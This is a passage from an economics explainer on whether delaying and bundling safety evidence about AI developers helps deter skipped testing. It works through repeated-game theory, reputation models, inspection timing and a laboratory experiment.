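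Targeted rewards would also work, without any delay. If each discovery could be traced to one developer and brought that developer customers worth 20 from its rival, skipping the tests would cost the developer 0.2 × 20 = 4 a month.

### Measures that change gradually

Much safety evidence comes from measures that fluctuate constantly, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, rather than from accidents or discoveries. No single movement in such a measure means much. Theorists model this kind of evidence as Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose average direction depends on the players' conduct. Any steady flow of independent news can be split into a gradual part of this kind and a part made up of sudden jumps, a mathematical result called the Lévy decomposition.

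Sannikov and Skrzypacz used this in their 2010 paper to analyse two-player games in general. They found that when players can act very frequently, sudden events can support both joint and targeted punishments, but gradual information can support only targeted ones.

To see why, suppose the monthly total of a shared safety score has a standard deviation of one point, and skipping the tests for the whole month lowers its average by one point. The audience punishes both developers whenever a reading falls in the worst 5 per cent of what careful testing produces. The table compares the likelihood ratio of such a reading with those of the two kinds of event above. Joint punishment needs a ratio above 1.4.

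| Evidence of skipped tests | Monthly reports | Daily reports | Hourly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one accident | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| No discovery | 1.22 | 1.007 | 1.0003 |
| Score in the worst 5 per cent | 5.2 | 1.44 | 1.08 |

The monthly score is the strongest evidence in the table, and the hourly score is nearly useless. Making the interval 100 times shorter cuts the gain from defecting for one interval by a factor of 100. But it cuts the chance of punishing an innocent party in each interval only by a factor of about ten, because random variation shrinks with the square root of time. Innocent parties are therefore punished about ten times as often each month.

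A stricter cut-off raises the ratio, because very bad readings are stronger evidence. If the audience punishes only the worst one in a thousand daily readings, the ratio rises to 1.8 and each developer keeps 5.1, compared with 0.8 at the 5 per cent cut-off. A stricter cut-off doesn't make hourly reporting work, however. To reach a ratio of 1.4, the audience would have to punish only readings so bad that careful developers produce them less than once in a billion billion hours. No penalty could be heavy enough to make such an unlikely punishment an effective deterrent.

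Releasing the same readings together at the end of the month works much better. Suppose the audience punishes developers if the month's total is in the worst 5 per cent. Skipping the tests for one day lowers the expected total by a thirtieth of a point and raises the chance of punishment by about 0.34 percentage points. A penalty of about 39 offsets the day's gain. It also deters longer lapses, because each further day of skipping adds at least as much risk. Careful developers are still punished one month in twenty, which lowers their average payoff by 1.9, to 8.1. Their payoff would be the same if they could change their conduct every hour, since the gain and the added risk would shrink together. This result again requires that developers not see the readings during the month.

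Targeted punishment also makes gradual evidence usable, but only if the evidence helps distinguish one player's deviation from another's. In one of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's examples, two partners earn 2 each if both work and nothing if neither does. If only one works, that partner gets −1 and the other gets 4. Their shared revenue fluctuates gradually. Moving payoff between them according to revenue can't motivate both, because one partner would gain when revenue was high and the other when it was low. If they act very frequently, their joint payoff cannot exceed 3, compared with 4 if both worked.

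In another version of the example, the partners work to prevent sudden losses, which arrive at an average rate of 0.25 if both work and 3.25 if one shirks. Joint punishment now works well because a penalty of only two-thirds of a unit per partner after each loss is enough to deter shirking. Mistaken punishments therefore reduce each partner's payoff by about 0.17, from 2 to 1.83.

If each developer has its own gradual measure, customers can respond to it immediately. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the best response is approximately linear, so the number of customers who move should be proportional to the change in the measure, rather than depend on a threshold as in joint punishment. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved a folk theorem for gradual signals with any number of players, so gradual noise alone does not prevent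 very patient players from cooperating.

Whether evidence counts as sudden depends on how much a single event reveals. If users file 1,000 complaints a day about a carefully tested system and 1,010 about a carelessly tested one, each complaint is a separate event but is only 1.01 times as likely after defection. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect frequent, weak events like these to behave much like gradual measures, although they offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

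### Why an average can hide the useful evidence

These results on gradual information assume that conduct changes the average of a measure but not how much it fluctuates. Fudenberg and Levine call this a knife-edge case for their single firm, because even a small effect on the fluctuations can change the result. A developer that skips its tests might keep the same average safety score but have more very good and very bad results.

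*Repeated Games with Frequent Signals* (Fudenberg and Levine 2009) gives an example based on sales. If a firm maintains its quality, a customer buys nothing with probability 1/8, one item with probability 3/4 and two items with probability 1/8. If the firm cheats, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Average sales are one item per customer either way, so they don't show whether the firm cheated. But a customer is twice as likely to buy none or two if the firm cheats, and two customers are four times as likely to buy a total of zero or four. As the number of customers in each period grows, the evidence becomes strong enough for the firm's best payoff to approach full efficiency.

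If cheating instead makes sales steadier, adding up many sales may help or harm cooperation, depending on how the individual sales are distributed. Two sets of sales can therefore add up to the same smooth pattern but support different amounts of cooperation, so Fudenberg and Levine warn against inferring how much cooperation is possible from the smooth approximation alone. They treat rare catastrophes, such as plane crashes and failed operations, separately as Poisson events.

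The firm in their example fixes its quality for each whole period, so the gains from adding up sales do not come purely from delaying reports. But the example does support keeping the details when results are bundled. If customers could see how many sales of each size the firm made, not just the total, the firm could approach full efficiency whenever cheating raised or lowered the variation in sales, provided each period contained enough sales.

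### Where bundling has most to offer

The case for bundling is strongest for noisy, gradual measures that don't show which developer is responsible, such as an industry-wide average of safety scores. The audience can respond only by withdrawing trust from everyone, and a single reading is too weak to justify that. The case is weakest for a serious accident that investigators can trace to one developer with capable rivals. The accident is strong evidence on its own, customers can switch to a rival at once without destroying much value, and a delay mainly gives a careless developer longer to profit.

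Other kinds of evidence fall between these extremes. When each developer has its own gradual score, customers can switch immediately and in proportion to the score, provided the developers are patient enough and customers have somewhere to go. When nobody can tell which developer caused an accident, only joint punishment is possible. In the example, joint punishment without any delay in reporting already leaves each developer with 8 out of 10, so bundling can recover at most the other 2.

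A regulator can sometimes change which of these cases applies. Replacing an industry-wide score with a separate score for each developer could remove most of the loss caused by deterrence that bundling is meant to reduce, without keeping developers from seeing their own results. It would achieve much less in a market with one dominant developer, or where customers treat one company's failure as evidence against all of them.

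## When the developer sees its own record first

The 1991 theorem requires that no one learn the results until the block ends, including the developers whose conduct produced them. This is unrealistic for most safety evidence. A developer runs its own tests, reads its own logs and hears from its own users, so it usually knows about a fault before the public does, and a regulator can't prevent this by delaying publication.

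### Coasting after a clean month

In the example with common failures, a developer earns 10 a month if it tests. Skipping the tests earns it 4 more but raises the chance of a failure from 0.5 to 0.75. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the best block lasted six months, and the audience punished only if all six months had failures. Suppose a single developer's customers see no results until the end of June and keep buying until then. If the developer can see its own results, it knows after its first month without a failure that no punishment can come, so it can skip the tests until July. On average, it would test for about two months and skip the other four.

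Two developers that share one industry-wide record do even worse. With two-month blocks, the penalty for two failures was 32. After a clean January, both developers skip the tests in February and earn nothing that month. After a failed January, both test in February and earn 10, but they face an even chance of the penalty, so each expects −6 overall. A failure in January therefore lowers each developer's expected earnings by only 6. Deterring skipping would take a drop of 16, so both skip the tests in January too. A penalty of 52 would restore testing in January, but each developer would then keep an average of 1 a month, half of what monthly disclosure allows.

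Counting faults against a threshold makes coasting less extreme. In the example with rare faults, the audience punished four or more faults in a year, and a penalty of about 280 was just enough to deter a developer from skipping one month's tests. But that penalty is just enough only if the developer knows nothing about the year so far. After a clean January, a fault in February is less likely to be the one that brings the total to four, so skipping February's tests adds only about 3.2 to the expected penalty, less than the 4 the developer gains by skipping. After a fault in January, skipping them would add about 11.

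In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) recalls an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which very severe punishment of very rare failures comes close to the ideal outcome. Holmstrom writes that the dynamic version "invites gaming".

### A separate penalty for every month

A different rule could deter skipping no matter what the developer has seen, but it would lose everything that bundling saved. The derivation below is not from any of the papers cited here, though it only repeats the one-month arithmetic behind the 1991 bound.

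Suppose the audience imposes a joint penalty at the end of a block of t months, and the penalty can depend on the record in any way. In the last month, whatever the developer has seen so far, the penalty after a failure must exceed the penalty after a clean month by at least g/(q − p), which is 16 in the example. A developer that tests still fails with probability p, so its expected penalty is at least p × g/(q − p) = g/(l − 1), or 8, above the penalty after a clean month.

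Now go back one month. The developer again knows the record up to that point, so the penalty it expects after a failure must again be at least 16 higher than after a clean month. Write W(h) for the penalty that a developer expects after record h if it tests from then on. Every month in the block gives the same inequality:

W(h) ≥ W(h followed by a clean month) + g/(l − 1).

Each month on the clean branch adds g/(l − 1). The penalty after a perfect record can't be less than zero, so the expected penalty for a block of t months is at least t × g/(l − 1).

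For six months the total is 48, compared with 8 when nobody sees the record. That is 8 a month, whatever the length of the block, and the developer's payoff returns to 2. Greater patience doesn't help, because discounting equally affects each month's gain and the penalty that offsets it. Once the developers can see the running record, bundling cannot give them more than monthly disclosure does.

Charging 16 for each failure and collecting the total at the end of the block is the simplest rule that deters skipping after every record at this minimum cost. A developer cannot game it, because another failure always adds 16 to the total, whatever came before.

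Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derived a rule of the same form in a different way. Their agent works over many periods and dislikes risk to a degree that doesn't depend on its wealth. The best pay scheme is linear in the number of times each kind of observable event occurred. They attribute this partly to the agent's many options for adjusting its conduct, which would let it exploit a complicated non-linear scheme. The drawback of incentives in their model is the risk the agent bears, whereas in the developers' case it is lost trust, so the two results are parallel but not identical.

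Under Radner's review strategy, patient parties come close to full efficiency even though the agent may coast after meeting its quota. That result doesn't carry over to two developers with a shared record, because Radner's principal keeps paying the agent while it coasts. An agent with a good record is therefore rewarded at the principal's expense, much as a developer gained its rival's customers under targeted punishment. When the two developers coast together, both lose, and neither is rewarded for the clean months.

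### Evaluations that the worker never sees

Bundling keeps its advantage if someone other than the developer holds the evidence. Fuchs (2005), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, studied an employer who privately judges a worker's output. The worker knows how much effort they made but not how well the work turned out. For example, a client may have sent the employer a confidential report, or an overseas buyer may be the only one who sees the condition of a supplier's goods on arrival.

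For a relationship with a fixed number of periods, Fuchs finds that the best contract gives the worker no feedback and destroys value only if every period was a failure. The expected cost of motivating the worker is then the same for any number of periods. With the failure rates above and an effort cost of 4, his formula gives an expected cost of 8 for the entire relationship. As in the 1991 theorem, the saving arises because one threat motivates the effort in every period as long as the worker learns nothing in between.

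How much the worker can safely learn depends on discounting. Fuchs proves that if the worker values all periods equally, any informative message makes the best contract unworkable. If the worker discounts the future, effort is hardest to motivate in the first period. Incentives in later periods are then somewhat stronger than they need to be, so messages that reveal very little do no harm.

The two-month example shows how small that slack is. Suppose the developers receive a hint about January's result before deciding whether to test in February. If the hint suggests a clean month and is right with probability r, there is still a 1 − r chance that January was a failure. Skipping February's tests then raises the chance of punishment by only 0.25 × (1 − r), so the penalty has to rise to 16/(1 − r).

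| Accuracy of the hint | Penalty needed | Payoff when very patient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no information) | 32 | 6.0 |
| 60 per cent | 40 | 5.0 |
| 70 per cent | 53 | 3.3 |
| 75 per cent | 64 | 2.0 |

A hint that is right three times in four removes the whole benefit of this rule. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the slack that Fuchs identifies is enough only for hints that are right up to 50.5 per cent of the time.

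Chan and Zheng (2009) analysed this intermediate case in general. They found that the loss grows with the correlation between the worker's own evaluation and the employer's, and falls to the level in Fuchs's model as the correlation disappears. Their best contract also discourages coasting directly. It punishes poor results late in the relationship even if earlier ones were good. For the same number of good evaluations, it gives a larger reward to a worker who improved than to one who declined.

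In an open-ended relationship, a worker who still has a job can infer something about their record even when the employer says nothing. Fuchs therefore considers reviews at fixed intervals, which can bring very patient parties arbitrarily close to full efficiency. He also shows that disregarding earlier results after each review is generally not the best policy for less patient parties, because an employer who takes those results into account can motivate the worker at a lower cost.

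In the 1991 theorem, a third party releases the results. An employer who sees them privately and gains from a bad evaluation has a reason to invent one. Fuchs's contract removes that incentive by destroying the money withheld from the worker, and he mentions baseball teams that give players' fines to charity. He also suggests hiring a supervisor on a fixed wage, who would gain nothing from a false report unless bribed. No money would then have to be destroyed. An outside evaluator of AI systems would similarly need a fee that didn't depend on its findings.

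### How much the players' ignorance is worth

Sugaya and Wolitzky measured the value of withholding feedback for a wide class of games in a paper first circulated as *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2023) and finalized as *Nonrecursive Dynamic Incentives* (2025). They compare two versions of the same repeated game. In the public game, every player sees each signal as it arrives. In the blind game, only a neutral mediator sees the signals, and it privately recommends an action to each player. The blind game can support every outcome that the public game can, and possibly more, because players who know less have fewer ways to cheat. Players in the blind game don't observe even their own payoffs, so a developer in that position couldn't see its own sales. Sugaya and Wolitzky concede that this is unrealistic, but it makes the blind game an upper limit on what secrecy could achieve.

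The loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks as the discount factor δ approaches 1. If players choose from a finite list of actions, such as testing or skipping, the loss in the public game shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). In the blind game it can shrink slightly faster, in proportion to √((1 − δ)/−ln(1 − δ)). Cutting 1 − δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the first expression by 10 and the second by about 14.

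Secrecy helps even less if players can adjust their conduct in small steps and the limit of what they can jointly earn is a smooth curve. The loss is then proportional to 1 − δ in both games, and withholding feedback reduces it by at most a constant factor. Review blocks do worse than immediate responses here because their loss still shrinks only at roughly the square-root rate. They rely on large, infrequent changes in payoffs, whereas small transfers between players barely reduce what they jointly earn.

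These findings seem to conflict with the example, where hiding a six-month record from very patient developers raises their payoff from 2 to 8.7, but the difference again comes from who can be punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that the evidence helps identify who deviated, so future payoffs can be transferred between players. Pooling signals makes the evidence more precise but requires larger rewards and punishments, which leave less room for such transfers, and the two effects nearly cancel out. They attribute the much larger benefits of secrecy in the work of Pearce and colleagues, Fuchs, and Holmstrom and Milgrom to the absence of transfers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, for instance, the agent is paid only once, at the end. Without feedback, a harsh penalty for falling below a threshold brings profits close to the ideal as the number of periods grows, but with feedback profits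 stay a fixed distance below the ideal.

The rates apply to very patient players and leave out constant factors. According to the 2023 version, these constants may matter more than the rate when δ is not very close to 1. In earlier work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found large benefits from privacy in some games with less patient players. A developer that expects its market to change completely within two years may be one of these less patient players.

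Secrecy also has a limit that no reporting schedule can overcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in any equilibrium, even of the blind game,

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

Detectability measures how far a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It is 0.25 if skipping the tests raises the chance of a failure from 0.5 to 0.75, but 0.01 if the chance rises only to 0.55. With the weaker evidence and a discount factor of 0.9, deterring a gain of 4 would require monthly payoffs with a standard deviation of at least 13. Payoffs that range from −5 to 15, as in the opening example, have a standard deviation of at most 10, so no arrangement of who learns what, and when, could keep this developer testing every month.

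### What a developer might not know

Whether bundling can work therefore depends on where each piece of evidence comes from. A developer already knows its own test results, internal incident reports and user complaints. Delaying their publication withholds them only from the audience, so it does not reduce the losses from joint punishment.

Other evidence may reach someone else before the developer. Outside evaluators may have unpublished findings that they haven't shared with the developer. A regulator may have confidential reports from the developer's employees, or complaints that customers sent only to the regulator. Several developers might report to a common body that knows the industry's total, while each developer knows only its own part.

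This evidence doesn't have to be strong, since bundling can sustain cooperation even where monthly disclosure of the same weak signals fails. It matters more that the developer can't predict the findings. If an evaluator uses public test questions, the developer can run them itself and will know roughly what the evaluator found. Unannounced tests with unpublished questions would be harder to anticipate. The evaluator could still reveal the result by asking for extra access or sending follow-up questions only after a bad month, so it would have to make the same requests after good months.

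An audience that has both kinds of evidence could base the verdict at the end of a block only on the findings hidden from the developer, and attach a fixed consequence to each incident the developer already knows about. Adding known incidents to the bundled verdict could weaken it, because a developer with a clean incident log would have reason to think it had already passed. Keeping an evaluator's findings from the developer also delays any repairs, a drawback that none of these models includes.

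## Models of a seller's reputation: how often to update the public record

An AI company with many customers resembles an eBay seller more than a partner in a joint project. Each customer only decides whether to buy, and relies on a public record of other customers' experiences. The marketplace or regulator that keeps this record can choose how often to update it.

### Publishing ratings in batches

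Dellarocas (2006), in *How Often Should Reputation Mechanisms Update a Trader's Reputation Profile?*, studied a seller who can gain by cheating on any sale and whose buyers leave noisy ratings. The model assumes pure moral hazard, meaning that buyers use the ratings to judge what the seller did, not what kind of seller it is. Marketplaces usually publish each rating as soon as a buyer posts it. Dellarocas compared this with a profile that changes only once every k sales, when it shows a summary of the last k ratings. He found that batching ratings can produce more cooperation if an honest seller's profit margin is high enough.

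According to Dellarocas's business school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business, publishing ratings in batches reduces the harm that mistaken ratings do to honest sellers, but it lets a fraudulent seller deceive more buyers before anyone finds out. He derived formulas for the best batch size, k, and by those formulas it is better in several realistic settings to update less often than after every sale.

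The 1991 formula for blocks helps explain why the profit margin matters. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from Dellarocas. Suppose bad ratings are as common as faults were in the earlier rare-fault example (one sale in ten for an honest seller, three in ten for a cheat), and that cheating again brings in an extra 4. The heaviest punishment buyers can impose is to leave the seller for good. The table shows how much an honest seller must earn per sale for that threat to deter cheating, at two different per-sale discount factors.

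| Buyers punish | Deterrence cost per sale (0.99) | Lowest workable profit (0.99) | Lowest workable profit (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad rating, published at once | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Two bad ratings in a batch of two | 1.0 | 3.0 | 25.7 |
| Three or more in a batch of twelve | 0.9 | 2.0 | 34.7 |
| Four or more in a batch of twelve | 0.6 | 3.8 | 100.7 |

A discount factor of 0.99 might describe a busy trader, and 0.9 one who sells rarely or may soon quit. For the busy trader, a batch of twelve with a limit of three bad ratings has a lower deterrence cost than immediate publication and works at a slightly lower profit. To deter the occasional trader, all of these batches require a profit of more than 25 on each honest sale, while immediate publication needs only 4.2. The marketplace would discard the rules that require a higher profit than the seller earns, then pick the one with the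 lowest deterrence cost.

These figures are based on the assumption that the seller can't see its ratings before the batch is complete. Even if a marketplace hides the ratings until then, an angry buyer can still complain directly to the seller.

They also leave out the buyers whom an undeterred seller cheats. A trader who plans to close its account will cheat on every sale. If the first bad rating ends its business, it makes about three sales on average before that happens. With batches of twelve and a limit of three, it makes about sixteen. A marketplace with many such traders could therefore lose more from the delay than its honest sellers gain.

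### Longer averages and reweighted ratings

A rolling average differs from a batched report, though a company could easily confuse the two. A fault rate for the past twelve months, updated every month, covers as much history as an annual report, but each new fault affects it at the next monthly update.

In *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005), Dellarocas found that a reputation system's maximum efficiency does not depend on how much history a seller's profile summarises. This maximum falls short of the ideal by a factor related to the chance that honest sellers receive unfair bad ratings.

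The figures above suggest why. Cheating raises the chance of a bad rating by 0.2, so each bad rating must cost the seller 20 to offset a gain of 4. The profile can spread that cost over the next ten sales, at 2 each, or over the next hundred, at 0.2 each. Either way, ignoring discounting, an honest seller gets an average of one bad rating in every ten sales and so loses an average of 2 per sale. Batches avoid this loss because one threatened punishment deters cheating on several sales.

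The number of past sales included in a seller's average rating affects which sellers behave honestly. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* (Aperjis and Johari, 2010) analyzes profiles that show the average rating over a fixed window of past sales, to find the window that makes honesty worthwhile in the widest range of conditions. Longer windows tend to make patient sellers more truthful but high-quality sellers less truthful.

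Discounting is one reason patience matters here. If a lie lowers the average by 1/N for the next N sales, and buyers pay in proportion to the average, the total loss before discounting is the same for every window. But for a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 per sale, the present value of the loss is only 59 per cent of that total with a ten-sale window, and 9 per cent with a hundred-sale window. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shares are 95 and 63 per cent. A long rolling average would therefore be a poor way to discipline a developer that doubts it will still be in business in two years.

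A rating can also give different weights to old and new evidence. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) worked out which rating system makes a worker try hardest in the standard career-concerns model, where workers make an effort to improve the market's beliefs about their ability. The best rating is a linear function of past observations, so, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear pay scheme, a worker never reaches a point where it is safe to reduce effort.

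The best rating is the sum of two running figures, one that follows the rater's belief and one that depends on the worker's preferences, rather than just the best estimate of the worker's ability. More effort today can lower some of the worker's later ratings, so some old successes eventually count against the worker. An audience that had all the underlying observations could calculate its own estimate and ignore the rating, so the system depends on withholding detail, but not on delaying the rating.

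### When customers don't know what kind of seller they face

In the 1991 model and in Dellarocas's, everyone knows what the seller wants, and the record serves only to reward and punish. Customers of a real company also use its record to find out what kind of company it is. A few developers might test thoroughly even when they didn't benefit, perhaps because of their founders' convictions; theorists call such a seller a commitment type. An ordinary developer, which tests only when it expects to benefit, may want customers to believe that it is a commitment type.

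*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives an example where each period a firm chooses high or low effort and a new customer chooses a customised or a standard product.

| Firm's payoff | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2 | 0 |
| **Low effort** | 3 | 1 |

Customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as low effort. If they know that the firm is ordinary and can see its past effort, a patient firm can earn any average payoff from 1 to 2. When the payoff is 1, customers expect no effort and the firm makes none.

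Now suppose that customers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm always makes high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate this commitment type. Customers buy the standard product only if they think high effort is less likely than low effort, so seeing high effort after such a purchase more than doubles the chance they give to the commitment type. Starting from 1 per cent, that chance can double at most six times before customers are convinced, so at most six of them buy the standard product. A patient firm loses little from those six purchases, so no equilibrium can leave it with a payoff near 1.

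Bundling slows this process. Suppose the firm has one customer a month and its record comes out every six months. By the same reasoning, a perfect half-year is certain to double customers' confidence only once. The firm might then need six reports, or three years, to overcome doubts that monthly disclosure would overcome in six months at most. This is a worst case, but it shows a benefit of frequent information that the 1991 theorem leaves out because its players have nothing to learn about one another.

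Customers can learn from noisy evidence even when no single reading is strong, though it takes longer. In *Building a Reputation Under Frequent Decisions*, Faingold (2005) proved that, in a broad class of games, a firm can build a reputation even when its decisions are so frequent that each signal becomes uninformative, the problem identified in 1991. If customers think there is any chance that the firm is the right commitment type, a sufficiently patient firm can secure nearly the payoff it would get by publicly committing to its best course of action. The same degree of patience is enough however short the interval between decisions.

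The published version, *Reputation and the Flow of Information in Repeated Games* (Faingold, 2020), expresses the firm's guaranteed payoff in terms of the flow of information, or how much the signals reveal per unit of time. It measures this flow by relative entropy, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. Faingold gives examples in which, as the intervals shrink, the payoff of a firm of known type falls to what it could earn in a single encounter. Adding a small chance of a commitment type makes reputation powerful again.

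Faingold and Sannikov (2011), in *Reputation in Continuous-Time Games*, found the same contrast when evidence arrives gradually and continuously. An earlier version, *Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games* (2007), stresses that neither patience nor more informative signals can prevent the collapse if the firm's type is known.

In the earlier example of the fluctuating safety score, hourly readings were too weak to support joint punishment. Customers can still use them to learn about a developer, because adding up a month of readings gives them all the information in the monthly total.

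A method based on relative entropy, which Mailath and Samuelson credit to the economist Olivier Gossner, can put a number on this. Suppose again that customers start with a 1 per cent belief in the commitment type and buy only if they think testing is at least as likely as skipping. A developer that always tests would lose, on average, no more than about 40 months of business before customers trusted it. This limit would be slightly lower with hourly reporting than with monthly reporting. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the developer is guaranteed at least about two-thirds of the payoff it would get from full trust. That guarantee is useful, but most start-ups would go bankrupt if they had no customers for three years.

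Actual learning may be faster. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to data from eBay and a survey. After 25 transactions, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95 per cent, even though the ratings were biased. A busy trader might make 25 sales in a week, while a developer that publishes safety reports quarterly would need more than six years to produce 25. Each report should, however, contain more evidence than one buyer's rating.

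Learning can have drawbacks too. Under noisy monitoring, an ordinary firm's reputation for commitment is temporary, because customers eventually learn that the firm is only imitating a committed one. A permanent record can also keep out sellers that have improved. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models a market in which sellers' quality changes over time and an intermediary stores buyers' feedback. When average quality is low, keeping records permanently eventually makes the market break down. The paper's remedy is to erase some old records, which is different from delaying new ones.

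### Fixed dates and surprise inspections

So far, the evidence has come from sales that would happen anyway. A regulator that pays for inspections must also decide when to inspect, and a firm that knows the date can prepare.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality directly, so the firm's revenue depends on what they believe about it. Each inspection reveals the firm's current quality to everyone. Effort today therefore raises revenue only at the next inspection, and only if quality hasn't changed again by then.

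Write r for the yearly discount rate, λ for how quickly quality can change, C for the cost of effort relative to the extra revenue from a perfect reputation, and T for the time until the next inspection. The firm keeps making full effort only if, at every moment,

expected value of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ C(r + λ)/λ.

The left-hand side is the value today of having good quality at the next inspection, and it shrinks as that inspection gets further away. In one of the paper's numerical examples, r is 0.1, λ is 1 and C is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.55.

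Suppose the regulator inspects once a year on a fixed date. Just after an inspection, the left-hand side is only 0.33, so the firm stops making an effort. It starts again about five and a half months later, when the next inspection is close enough to make effort worthwhile. To prevent this lapse while keeping fixed dates, the regulator would have to inspect every six and a half months, or 1.84 times a year. Even then, the firm would have more incentive than it needed just before each date.

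If inspections occur at random at a constant rate of m a year, the firm cannot use the time since the last one to predict the next. The left-hand side is always m/(m + r + λ), which reaches 0.55 when m is 1.34. Random timing sustains full effort with 27 per cent fewer inspections. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant random rate is the cheapest way to sustain full effort if the regulator values inspections only as an incentive.

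Scheduled reviews work better than random inspections when the regulator mainly wants information, for example to find a hazard before it causes an accident. A scheduled review can wait until the regulator's knowledge is out of date, whereas a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates tend to be best when inspections are cheap or when good conduct costs the firm little. They cite the periodic aircraft checks that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires.

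When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. In a version of the model where quality varies continuously, with the same three values, the regulator waits about two months after inspecting a firm. It then inspects roughly a quarter of the firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a rate of 1.34 a year.

In this model, the condition for full effort is the same whether or not the firm can observe its own quality. Surprise inspections can therefore motivate a developer that sees its own test results, even though hiding those results from the public until the end of a block cannot. The regulator also never gains by withholding an inspection's findings, because that would weaken the firm's incentive. Under the model's assumptions, the regulator should keep the inspection date secret and publish the result at once.

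The model is less informative about the problem bundling was meant to solve, the cost of deterrence, because it has no such cost to reduce. Inspections reveal quality without error, and revenue rises in proportion to reputation. A careful firm can be unlucky and fail an inspection, but its gains and losses of reputation average out, so its expected revenue is the same however often the regulator inspects. Varas and colleagues also leave out fines, which they expect would favour scheduled reviews, and their main model has no outside news such as accidents or complaints.

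Research on other inspection problems gives mixed support for unpredictable timing. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) considers a medical board that can dismiss a physician but can't use pay as an incentive. The best monitoring again produces bad news at random times. As time passes without bad news, it becomes less likely to arrive but more informative if it does.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) find that random inspections are best if work mainly prevents breakdowns, and periodic ones are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs. Safety testing is mostly meant to prevent breakdowns, so this result favours random inspections of AI developers, at least for the part of their work that a safety promise covers.

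Self-reporting can reverse the conclusion. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a regulator wants a firm both to comply with a rule and to admit when it isn't complying. The regulator gets the most compliance by inspecting on predictable dates and suspending inspections while the firm has a reported problem. A developer that reliably reports its own faults may therefore need fewer surprise inspections than one that leaves others to find its faults.

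## What laboratory experiments found

The models so far describe what players could achieve if they calculated well and expected others to do the same. Evdokimov and Rahman tested whether real people cooperate more when they receive noisy evidence in bundles, and found that they cooperated less.

### A direct test of bundling

The experiment paired 248 University of Minnesota undergraduates anonymously at computers. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and the computer recorded both players' choices every 0.15 seconds. In each of these periods, two cooperators earned 15 points each and two defectors earned 2 each. If only one defected, that player earned 20 and the other nothing. A match ended at random after an average of 700 periods, or a little under two minutes, and the players then got new partners.

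During a match, players saw a line that moved up or down by one step each period, but not their partner's choices or their own earnings. The line had a 75 per cent chance of going up if both players cooperated and a 50 per cent chance if either or both defected. A downward step therefore suggested a defection but didn't show whose. In some versions of the experiment, players watched the line move live. In others, they saw its movements for each block of 100 periods, or 15 seconds, only when the block ended.

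In theory, these conditions favor bundling because the evidence is frequent and weak, the only possible punishment is a joint one, and nobody can see the running record. The limit for a pair is 20 points a period with live signals, but blocks of 100 periods would allow more than 29 out of a possible 30.

The table shows the estimated effects of delaying the signal and of letting players send each other messages.

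| | Live signal, no messages | Effect of delay | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time a player cooperated | 56% | −10 points | +11 points |
| Points per player per period | 9.9 | −1.3 | +1.4 |
| Share of time both cooperated | 33% | −9 points | +15 points |
| Share of time both defected | 24% | +6 points | −11 points |

Players who watched the signal live earned almost exactly 10 points each, the most the theory allows. Those who saw it in blocks could have earned more than 14.5 each but averaged about 8.6. Delaying the signal also reduced earnings in an earlier pilot with 66 people and different payoffs.

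### Why the delay did not help

The result is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that bundling makes a better outcome possible. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under any reporting schedule, and the proof gives no reason to expect people to avoid it. But anyone who used the theorem to predict these students' behavior would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Small errors of reasoning can't easily explain this, because delay should still help players who are only approximately rational, as Evdokimov and Rahman point out.

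Much of the difference already appeared in the players' first choices. Pairs in which both players cooperated at the start of a match spent 41 percentage points more of it in mutual cooperation than pairs in which both defected. After controlling for these opening choices, the estimated effect of delay on mutual cooperation fell from 9 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Delay therefore seems to have made people less willing to start cooperating, before they had any evidence about their current partner. Delay had no clear effect in the unpaid practice match, so players may have become more cautious after trying the delayed format.

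Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that delay makes it harder for players to learn what kind of partner they have. A player who sees the line climb in the first few seconds has some reason to keep cooperating, while one who must wait 15 seconds risks being exploited the whole time. Frequent information has a similar benefit in the reputation models. The experiment did not measure what players believed about each other, so this is only a possible explanation.

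The players paid attention to the bundles. By the paper's estimates, a block that looked like full cooperation led to about 27 percentage points more cooperation in the next block than one that looked like steady defection. With live signals, the difference was 24 points.

Delay also seems to have stopped players from reacting to bad luck mid-block, as it should. With live signals, cooperation began high in each block, declined, and recovered after a pause in which players clicked to continue. Evdokimov and Rahman suggest that players gave up when the line fell too far and started afresh in the next block. With delayed signals, cooperation did not decline in this way, but it was lower overall.

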